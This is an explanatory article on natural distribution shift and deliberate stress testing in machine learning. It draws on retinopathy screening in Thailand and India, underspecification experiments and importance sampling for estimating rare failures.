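# Natural Distribution Shift and Deliberate Stress Tests as Sources of Learning Signal in Machine Learning

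## What are natural shifts and stress tests?

Machine learning builds a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples. To make software that recognises road signs, a developer collects photographs labelled with the correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match. This works well as long as later inputs resemble the training examples, but often they don't, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner or an app spreads to another country. These changes are natural shifts. In stress tests, developers vary the inputs deliberately, by blurring images, rewording questions or staging a near-collision on a test track, to find a model's failures before users encounter them. Both kinds of variation can help improve the model, but they differ in which failures they reveal, how trustworthy the resulting failure rates are, and who gets hurt in the process.

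The standard set-up assumes that a model will be used on data from the same source as its training examples. Each example pairs an input X, such as a photograph, with a label Y, the correct answer. The training distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each pairing in that source. Training looks for a function f with a small average loss, where the loss ℓ(f(X),Y) measures how bad the prediction f(X) is when the correct answer is Y. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) writes this objective as the expected loss E[ℓ(f(X),Y)] over P, which training approximates by averaging over the examples it has. In a held-out test, developers set some examples aside at random before training and score the model on them afterwards. D'Amour and colleagues describe a good score as a contract about the model's aggregate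 performance on future data from P.

A distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X,Y), differs between training and use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) adopted this definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding six names for the phenomenon in the literature. A shift need not hurt the model, but without assumptions about how the two distributions relate, nothing guarantees that the model will perform well. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat". No algorithm that had only the new, unlabelled pictures could detect the change.

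### Three ways for data to shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts what students know, sorts shifts by which factor changes. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. The textbook's example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that must then label cartoons of them. The pictures look different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule connecting picture to label stays the same.

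In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. During a flu season, for example, more people have flu, but it produces the same symptoms as before. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a fever, as do 10% of people without it. When 5% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has about a 30% chance of having it. When 20% have flu, that chance rises to 67%. P(Y|X) has therefore changed too, and a model that learned the old probabilities will miss cases. For this reason, Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie the definitions to the direction of cause. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prior probability shift for problems where the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms.

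In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed. For example, the same fizzy drink has different names in different parts of the United States, so a system that has learned the right word in one region will be wrong in a region that uses a different one. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, since P(Y|X) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. P(X) and P(Y|X) can also change together, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that case aside because they considered it rarer and impossible to solve.

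### Who chooses the cases

Natural shifts and stress tests differ in who chose the cases. The notation above doesn't include the reason the data changed, so real fog and a fog filter both appear as a change in P(X).

A natural distribution shift is a difference between training data and later data that arises in the world, without anyone creating it to test the system. In a stress test, a designer makes or selects inputs that pose a chosen difficulty; D'Amour and colleagues describe these as "specifically designed inputs". Often the designer uses an engineered perturbation, a deliberate change to an input such as added blur or a staged swerve by another car. The designer can also select existing inputs without changing them. For example, D'Amour and colleagues count scoring a model separately on each skin type as a stress test, although it alters no images.

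People can cause natural shifts. The textbook describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would then have faced a drastic shift when used on real patients. The company would have caused this shift unintentionally. Spammers are a harder case, because they deliberately write messages to get past a filter, which is as adversarial as anything a tester does. The shift they cause is still natural under the definition above, because their aim is to reach customers rather than to evaluate the filter.

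Some sources of test cases are partly natural and partly designed. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a dataset of unaltered photographs that its collectors kept only if a standard image classifier misclassified them. This selection makes the dataset a stress test built from natural material, so failure rates on it don't show how often classifiers fail on photographs in general. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing an unreleased model by having it respond to prompts from users' past conversations. An engineer sets up the test, but the prompts come from ordinary use, and sampling them without regard to difficulty keeps each kind about as common as it is in ordinary use.

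Simulators built from recorded traffic can become less realistic partway through a run. The simplest kind, log replay, moves every other road user along its recorded path. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) explains that this motion is faithful, but the surrounding cars cannot respond, so the interaction stops being realistic as soon as the tested car departs from the recording. In *AETHER* (2026), a testbed for planners (the software that picks a self-driving car's path), 39 to 47% of log-replay runs ended in a collision across four planners, mostly because a recorded vehicle drove into the back of a test car that had left its original path. When the same vehicles could react, collisions of that sort fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. Collisions that were the planner's own fault went from 113 to 139, a difference too small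 to distinguish from chance. Most of the crashes under log replay therefore happened because the recorded vehicles could not react. *AETHER* did not test whether the reactive vehicles drive as people do.

More flexible simulators allow more of a test to be designed. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, describes one that can start from a past drive and simulate what would have happened if its car had gone ahead instead of yielding. The opening seconds come from the real drive, and a model of the world generates everything after the changed decision.

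Researchers use the word "natural" in different ways, which causes confusion. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) contrast it with "synthetic". They call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. They therefore classify ImageNet-A as a natural shift, along with ObjectNet, a test set of objects in varied scenes that D'Amour and colleagues list among their stress tests. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report a different usage, in which the opposite of natural robustness is adversarial robustness, meaning stable performance under manipulations designed to mislead the model. Natural robustness then covers noise and other disturbances that occur spontaneously in use. A test with simulated fog is synthetic for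 Taori and colleagues, but under the second contrast it would normally count as a test of natural robustness, because the fog isn't meant to mislead the model.

Standards have not settled the matter. A draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) lists synthetic and natural shift as two causes of distribution shift, but places adversarial robustness in a separate category, robustness within the system's intended domain. A claim that a model is "robust" is therefore hard to interpret without further detail. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make this point about systems that learn by acting in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the ranking of methods varied with which part of the interaction changed, such as the starting state or the environment's response to an action, and they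 ask authors to name the change they tested.

### What a case can teach

A learning signal is information from a case about what a training algorithm or a developer should change. In evaluation, the signal goes to people, who look at the failure and decide how to respond, for example by collecting more data, replacing a camera or postponing a release. A single failure can justify a response if it is serious enough and its cause is clear.

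In training, a case can change the model without anyone looking at it. The case contributes to the loss, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, the case affects the reward, a number that the system learns to increase. Frequency matters much more in training than in evaluation, because training works on an average, and a rare case contributes little to an average unless someone repeats it or gives it extra weight. Labels matter too. A photograph of a foggy road has no ordinary supervised loss until somebody labels it, whereas an artificially fogged copy of a labelled photograph keeps the original label.

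The same failure can serve both purposes in turn. In OpenDriveLab's *World Engine*, a system for training self-driving models, developers search driving logs for naturally occurring situations in which the deployed model fails. They rebuild those scenes as three-dimensional environments, deliberately generate harder variations, and train the model on the results by reinforcement learning. Training on generated scenes can also teach a model to rely on flaws in the simulation, which the textbook illustrates with a roadside detector. Its developers trained it partly on images from a video-game engine, and it did very well on further images from the same engine. It failed badly in a real car because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

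A fair comparison of the two sources has to include coverage, realism and risk. Coverage is the share of important situations that a set of cases contains. Somebody has to decide which situations are important, and the ISO draft describes two ways to list them. The top-down method breaks the intended domain into weather, lighting and road conditions, while the bottom-up method starts from failures in the field. A designer working top-down can include rare combinations of conditions at will, but only those she thinks of. Field data contain situations nobody thought of, but a particular rare combination may take years to appear.

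Realism is how closely test cases and their setting match what the system meets in use. Which similarities matter depends on what the test is for. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic, compared models on how closely they matched recorded driving and how they behaved when the self-driving car did something new. MTR tracked the recorded paths less closely than CTG but had fewer collisions with a car that departed from the log. A simulator can therefore do well on an easily measured kind of realism and still lack the kind the test needs.

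Tamponi and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Waiting for failures to occur naturally can expose patients or other road users to that harm. A staged test can produce the failure in a safe setting, provided the test itself is conducted safely.

### One road-sign classifier in three conditions

Suppose a classifier reads road signs from a car's camera, and one in a thousand of its training photographs shows fog. It gets 99% of clear signs right and 70% of foggy ones. On a held-out test set with the same share of fog, its accuracy is 98.97%, which almost completely hides the weakness. In a week when half of all images are foggy, accuracy falls to 84.5%, although neither the classifier nor the meaning of any sign has changed. This is an ordinary case of covariate shift. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation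 Models Robustness* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a network trained on clean, sunny images struggles in rain.

The developer learns from the foggy week that fog matters on these roads and with this camera, and roughly how much. The cause is less clear, because the signs were wet, oncoming cars had their headlamps on, and the lens may have misted over. The log alone does not show which of these hurt performance. If the route had only a handful of stop signs, the log also contains almost nothing about stop signs in fog. Once someone has labelled the images, though, they can be used directly for training, and they include the wet signs and headlamps that came with the fog.

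To test a classifier on synthetic fog, the developer applies a filter to clear photographs, so that every foggy sign has a clear twin with the same label. The ISO draft calls this a minimal pair, two data points that differ only in the property under test. If the classifier reads the clear twin correctly and the foggy one wrongly, the added fog caused the error. She can thicken the filter step by step to find the density at which accuracy collapses, and do so for every type of sign, including those the car rarely passes. She cannot learn from the filter how often fog of that density occurs, or whether real fog looks like it. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, but a crude filter whitens the whole picture evenly, so a classifier trained on it may only learn to handle even whitening.

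The sticker test differs from the fog tests because the designer searches for the most harmful input. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that a plain black or white sticker in the right place on a sign can make a classifier choose the wrong sign with up to 90% confidence. A human driver would hardly notice such a patch. For the signs in the study, a sticker at one shared position could fool the classifier on every sign. The researchers pasted the stickers onto Street View images because altering real signs may be illegal or dangerous. The result shows that the classifier depends on a small region of the sign, which neither kind of fog would have isolated. The developer can then train on stickered images with their correct labels or check the classifier's answer against a map. She can't use the result to estimate a failure rate for ordinary driving, because a search over images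 doesn't measure how many people put stickers on signs, or where.

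## What does an ordinary held-out test miss?

Two models can perform equally well on a held-out test and still work in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues use "pipeline" for the full procedure that trains and validates a model, and they call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. The held-out test provides no basis for choosing among models whose loss is within a small margin of the best, yet the developer ends up with just one of them. Which one may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

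Much simpler models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues use the example of a standard epidemic model, in which infected people transmit a disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, so cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.2 per day, and both would fit the first weeks equally well. But the fraction of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is 15% in the first case and 48% in the second. Both models would pass a held-out test made of other days from those same weeks.

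In an underspecified pipeline, the data don't determine which model training produces, so retraining with a new seed can replace a model that will fail in use with one that won't, or the reverse. The start-up's blood test had a different fault. Its data rewarded the wrong rule, so retraining would have produced another classifier that distinguished students from older men. If F contains models that behave well, a developer can look for one without giving up held-out accuracy, provided she has a test that distinguishes them from the others.

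### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that can do this. A stratified test splits an existing test set by some feature, such as skin type, and scores each group separately. Suppose a tenth of patients belong to a minority group. A model that is right for 90% of each group has the same overall accuracy as one that is right for 92% of the majority and 72% of the minority, so only the separate scores show the difference. This test requires data that records the feature, and scores for small groups are noisy.

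A shifted test measures average performance on a distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution in a chosen way. The tester can corrupt images, as the ImageNet-C benchmark does with blur and pixelation, or collect images from another camera.

In a contrastive test, the tester takes a single input x, applies a change T that should not affect the answer, and checks whether the model's output for T(x) differs from its output for x. For instance, T might swap "he" for "she" in a sentence about a doctor. Average accuracy can hide such failures. If a change in lighting makes a model wrong on ten patients' images it used to get right, and right on ten it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same even though its answers for twenty patients have changed.

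### Fifty models that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models with almost identical procedures to find out whether real pipelines are underspecified. In the largest image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same data and changed only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only about 0.3 points, so the seed mattered far more for some distortions than for others.

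More pretraining data did not remove the effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 versions of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images, and varied the seed only during fine-tuning, the last stage of training. These models scored about 86% on ordinary images and again differed by only about a tenth of a point. On images with reduced contrast, the standard deviation of their scores was 1.9 points. D’Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, add that a model's rank on one distortion may be a poor guide to its rank on another. The best of fifty models on pixelated images may therefore not be a good one for motion blur.

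The medical experiments used the same design. One pipeline detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The models differed only in the seed at fine-tuning, and the researchers tested them on several camera types, one of which was absent from the training data. Performance on the new camera varied more between models than the ordinary test suggested. The other pipeline recognised skin conditions from photographs. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy within particular skin types varied. The skin-type result is somewhat uncertain because trained laypeople estimated the types from old photographs and may have made mistakes.

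The hospital records used to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, contain both physiological signals, such as the level of a substance in the blood, and operational ones, such as the hour a nurse drew the sample or the fact that a doctor ordered a test. Both help prediction, but a hospital can change its routines without any change in its patients' kidneys. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using three types of neural network with five random seeds each. They then shifted the times in the records, and in a second version also removed all but a basic panel of laboratory results. The models had performed similarly on held-out data, but these changes altered their decisions to different degrees and for different patients, showing that some models depended more on the hospital's routines than others.

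The experiments undermine the assumption that two models with the same score are interchangeable, but they don't establish that a particular medical product is unsafe. D'Amour and Heller describe the eye and skin models as research pipelines validated only on randomly held-out data, whereas makers of regulated devices must do more, including clinical validation. Choosing stress tests also remains difficult for developers. The researchers tested a new camera because they already suspected that cameras matter, and D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that designing tests that cover possible failures well is a major challenge.

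### The eye clinics in Thailand

The most detailed description of what happens when a high-scoring system reaches a clinic also comes from retinopathy screening. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the reply typically took one to two weeks for eyes that looked normal to the nurse. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) puts the wait at up to ten weeks. Google Health's system could identify signs of retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

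Google's researchers had already tested the system on images from Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a validation on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, about as close to the intended use as a stored dataset gets. All the images were gradable, meaning clear enough for a diagnosis, so images too poor to grade could not lower the score.

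Beede and her colleagues then studied the system in use, regularly visiting 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months to observe how nurses handled eye screenings and to interview them (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The nurses were working in ordinary conditions, scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system's designers had set it to reject any picture below a quality threshold, and it rejected more than a fifth of the pictures.

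The threshold had the reasonable aim of preventing bad guesses, but it caused problems for patients and nurses. When the system rejected a picture, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and they were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease. The software also had to upload every picture for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that in the first two hours "we could only screen 10 patients."

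The system also had benefits. Some nurses had hoped to use it to improve their own readings, or to back them up in front of doctors who dismissed them. Beede found that it could help nurses identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner. She told MIT Technology Review about one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

The system could still diagnose the disease. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020, measured 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. The system caught 91.4% of such cases, while the regional specialists who checked its work caught 84.8%. A developer who looked only at these figures would conclude that the move from the laboratory to the clinic had gone well. In the terms of the previous section, poor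 lighting is a shift in P(X), which a tester could have imitated by darkening photographs. The slow internet delayed the photographs but didn't change them, so it was not a shift in the data, and no test of the classifier alone, whether held-out or stress test, would have detected the delay.

### Images that nobody can grade

How a study treats poor images can greatly change the accuracy it reports. If a system rejects 20 of 100 patients' photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives 76 patients a correct answer, but a study that excludes the rejected images will report 95% accuracy. Such exclusions are common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies of retinopathy screening had excluded ungradable images from their results. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of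 Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review of deployed systems, found that the ungradable share ranged from 3% to 24% across several studies. In another study, the AI called 36% of images ungradable, compared with 16% for the ophthalmologist, and would have referred 41% of images, compared with 24% for manual diagnosis.

A more recent deployment had the opposite problem. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) followed a system at a community health centre in Moga, India, where staff took 1,372 photographs of 686 eyes from 343 people. Human graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable, 21 of them in people with cataracts, which cloud the lens. The AI rejected only four eyes. This is a great success if judged by rejection rate, which was the problem in Thailand, but it means the system gave an answer for 46 eyes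 that the graders considered unreadable.

The AI also missed more disease than the headline figures suggest. The human graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the AI in 124. The study reports the AI's sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it flagged, as 99.6%, and its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it cleared, as 64.7%. That sensitivity can't be right, because a system that flagged 124 eyes cannot have caught nearly all of 189. The counts fit if the two percentages were swapped, in which case the AI missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy. For macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, the study reports a sensitivity of 26.5%, or about 9 of the 34 affected eyes. Comparing only the referral totals, 99 for the AI and 109 for the human graders, would hide most of the AI's referral errors. Its sensitivity for cases needing referral was 78.9%, so it missed roughly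 23 of the 109 and referred about 13 others.

Few medical AI products have had even this much scrutiny. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025. He could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

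### Taking the picture away

The system in Moga answered when the picture was unreadable. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested what six general-purpose models, since superseded, do when there is no picture. They used multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with medical images, taken from two benchmarks named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. On 743 NEJM questions, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On 1,141 JAMA questions, it scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them.

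A small drop doesn't prove that a model ignores images, since many of the JAMA questions may be answerable from the text. The size of the drop can still distinguish models that the ordinary score does not. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored 84.8% on JAMA, but without images Gemini lost 9.9 points and o3 lost 2.1. This comparison is looser than D'Amour's, which used copies of a model with different seeds, because Gemini and o3 come from different companies. In both cases, though, the held-out score didn't show how each model reached its answers.

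For a stricter test, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Guessing among the five options would give 20% accuracy. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4% without them because it usually declined to answer. GPT-4o therefore ranks last on accuracy here, although a patient would surely want a model to refuse to diagnose an absent image.

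So GPT-5 was getting some answers from something other than the picture, and Gu and colleagues ran further tests to find out what. When they replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its text-only accuracy fell to exactly 20%, while its accuracy with images rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. This suggests that the original options had helped the model identify the right answer without the picture, perhaps because it had memorised questions that were publicly available online. Shuffling the options gave weaker evidence. It lowered GPT-5's text-only score by 5.7 points, or ten questions, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model relied on the format. But the same shuffle raised its score with images by 4.6 points, or eight questions, which they say may be random variation. The ten-question drop is only slightly larger, so it could be random too.

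In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped the image in each for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, but concede that the new images may be harder to read. GPT-5 still chose the new correct answer about half the time, so it was evidently using the image to some extent.

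### Tracing a failure to its cause

Removing an image isolates one cause of error, just as adding fog to a clear road sign did. Using several different perturbations can sort failures by type. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on several perturbations separately. All four were equally good at recognising which cases were urgent. When the tester introduced a contradiction, only GPT-5 reversed correct judgements, in 5 of 40 cases. Emotionally loaded material also lowered GPT-5's score by 39%. A developer who knew only that GPT-5 sometimes failed with distressed patients would not know which of these problems to work on.

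A natural shift, like the foggy week, seldom isolates one cause. Suppose a screening system makes 10% more errors in a second clinic, which has a different camera, worse light and older patients. The log records only the total difference in errors, to which at least three factors and any interactions between them could have contributed. For example, the new camera might work well in good light and the old camera in poor light, while the new camera in poor light produces unreadable pictures. Three factors with two settings each make eight combinations, of which the developer has observed two. More clinics help if they mix the factors differently, but if every clinic with the new camera is also badly lit, data from a thousand more patients won't separate the effects of camera and light. The 2025 review of deployed systems mentions an Australian case in which an AI trained on images from a Chinese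 population had lower specificity for Aboriginal Australians than for other Australians. The comparison alone doesn't establish whether the difference came from the eyes themselves, from other illnesses or from the conditions in which staff took the pictures.

Perturbations can also mislead us about causes, as the swapped images illustrate. A deliberate change to one feature can accidentally alter another, and an effect measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others. For example, if lighting affects the model's performance only with the new camera, darkening photographs from the old camera won't show that effect.

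The larger limitation is that testers can only vary factors they have thought of. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, a study of two retinopathy systems, found that one of them could not analyse 7.8% of patients because of missing images. It required two pictures of each eye, which is a problem for people who have only one eye. A tester who works by blurring and darkening pictures could go for years without discovering this. Users can also behave in ways testers don't expect. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab but gave volunteers worse results than a Google search, because of how the volunteers prompted them. The volunteers were part of a study, but they wrote their own questions.

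Natural failures can still be explained. In Thailand, researchers found the explanation by observing the clinics and talking to the nurses. A log of rejected images would not have recorded the queue outside or the rush to get through it. Once observers suspect the lighting, a tester can check it on darkened photographs, which would help a developer decide whether to retrain the model or buy better lamps. Beede's team could help patients without settling that question first. They changed the research protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's records, instead of automatically sending the patient to an ophthalmologist.

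## How much testing does it take to find a rare failure?

Google's system in Thailand rejected more than a fifth of the pictures, so a nurse had at least a 95% chance of seeing a rejection within her first 14 pictures. A failure that affects one patient in a million is much harder to find. The prospective study in Thailand followed 7,651 patients and had less than a 1% chance of including even one such case.

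Both figures come from the same formula. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of natural cases, and the cases are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Each case goes well with probability 1 − p, and n cases all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

When the failure rate p is small, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester therefore needs about 3/p cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is 3,000 cases if the system fails once in a thousand and 3 million if it fails once in a million. Running 1/p cases gives only about a 63% chance.

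Measuring how often a failure happens takes far more cases than seeing it once. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calculates that a standard error of a tenth of the true rate p requires about 100/p cases, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, accept less precision and suggest about a million samples for an event that happens once in 100,000. That would produce about ten failures and a standard error of about a third of the rate. To explain why such rare failures matter, they point out that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

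### When nothing goes wrong

The same formula also shows how high the failure rate could be after n cases with no failures. A true rate above 3/n is hard to believe, because it would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who read about operations with a complication rate of zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks out of monitored beds. If the first 100 patients come to no harm, the true risk could still be as high as 3%, which few hospitals would knowingly accept.

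The 3% is an upper limit, and the data fit a risk of zero better. In drug safety, people sometimes mistake this limit for an estimate of the risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies to use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, especially if the trials were small.

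A clean run also counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. A log of the retinopathy system's answers in Moga, for example, would not have shown that some were based on unreadable pictures.

The cases must also be independent and come from the conditions that the tester cares about. Three thousand photographs of one road sign on one afternoon provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate encounters. If the weather changes, the limit calculated from tests in the old weather no longer applies.

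### Testing dangerous cases more often

Suppose a system meets a dangerous context once in 10,000 cases, such as dense fog at night for the road-sign classifier, and fails in 1% of them. For now, suppose it never fails anywhere else. Its real failure rate is

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

A tester who waits for natural cases needs about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If she can stage the dangerous context, she needs about 300, because only about that many of the 3 million natural cases would have been dangerous, and the rest could not have produced a failure.

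Her 300 tests will produce about three failures, a rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times the system's failure rate in use. Stratified testing corrects this overestimate. The tester scores each group of cases separately, as D'Amour and colleagues did, but then multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's natural share of cases and adds up the results.

Only natural data can supply those proportions. By Owen's formula, it takes about a million natural cases to establish, to within 10 percent, that fog at night makes up one case in 10,000. That is still a lot, but the tester only has to check the weather in each case, without running the system or waiting for it to fail. If she gets the share wrong by a factor of three, her estimate of the failure rate will be wrong by the same factor.

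Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual cases, so it works even when cases don't fall into neat groups. Let P(x) be the probability that case x comes up naturally, and q(x) the probability that it comes up in the test. Let h(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws n cases from q, runs the system on each, and gives each case the weight P(x)/q(x). Her estimate of the natural failure rate is the weighted average

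(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If dangerous contexts make up half of the test, each one gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and each ordinary case gets 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. In 600 tests, about 300 will be dangerous and about three of those will fail, so the estimated failure rate is 3 × 0.0002/600, or one in a million. Developers of self-driving cars weight staged encounters this way.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that if the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, her estimates would average out to the true rate. To see why, take the average value of one weighted result under q:

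Σ q(x) h(x) P(x)/q(x) = Σ P(x) h(x)

The q's cancel, leaving the natural failure rate on the right-hand side. The tester can therefore choose almost any q, but the exceptions matter a great deal.

### The failure nobody staged

Now suppose the classifier has a second weakness. In ordinary contexts, once in a million cases, it misreads a sign next to a particular advertisement. The true failure rate doubles to two in a million, but a test confined to dangerous contexts misses half of the failures and still gives an estimate of one in a million. Running more of the same tests only makes the tester more confident in the wrong number.

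The cancellation works only for cases that q can produce. If q(x) is zero for the sign next to the advertisement, that case never enters the sum on the left, although it belongs in the sum on the right. The support condition therefore requires q(x) to be greater than zero wherever P(x)h(x) is, so that the test has some chance of reaching every case where natural failures occur. A tester usually doesn't know which cases those are, so Owen recommends the safer rule of making q(x) greater than zero wherever P(x) is.

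Barely meeting the condition isn't much better than breaking it. Suppose the tester includes ordinary contexts, but only as one case in a thousand. Each then has a weight of about 1,000. In a test of 1,000 cases, she will see about one ordinary case, almost certainly miss the second weakness, and report a failure rate of about one in a million. In about one in a million such tests, she will find the advertisement. That single failure adds 1,000/1,000 to her estimate, so she will report that the system fails 100% of the time. The average over all these tests is two in a million, which matches the theory, but no single test gives an estimate close to that.

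The formula for the variance shows the same problem:

variance of the estimate = (1/n) [Σ P(x)² h(x)/q(x) − μ²]

Here μ is the true failure rate. If a failure x is fairly likely under P but very unlikely under q, dividing by q(x) produces a very large term. When the weights have no upper limit, the variance can be infinite.

Owen shows how easily this happens with a software project of ten tasks, each of which takes a random amount of time. The project typically takes 18 days, and the rare event is that it takes more than 70. His first attempt at importance sampling made every task four times as long on average. One of the 10,000 simulated projects carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole sample was equivalent to about five equally weighted observations. He got a much better result by lengthening only the four tasks whose delays hold up the entire project. With 200,000 simulations,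 he estimated the probability at 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than plain sampling would have given.

A single observation with 43% of the weight is a visible warning, but Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that an estimate can be wrong without any such warning. In their example, the input X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if X is too high or too low. The tester knows only about the high failures and centres her test distribution on them. Suppose the system fails above 4 and below −2. The true failure rate is about 2.3%, nearly all of it from the low side. A test distribution centred on 4 produces a value below −2 about once in a billion draws, so the tester will almost certainly see only the high failures and estimate a rate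 of 0.003%, about 700 times too low. Her results will agree with each other, and the usual error estimate will look fine. The support condition technically holds, since a bell curve never reaches zero. She would probably have discovered the mistake by testing about 130 natural cases.

Automated search carries the same danger. Owen ran a popular method that repeatedly moves the test distribution towards the failures found so far. When either of two quantities could cause a failure, the method concentrated on one and underestimated the failure rate by about half.

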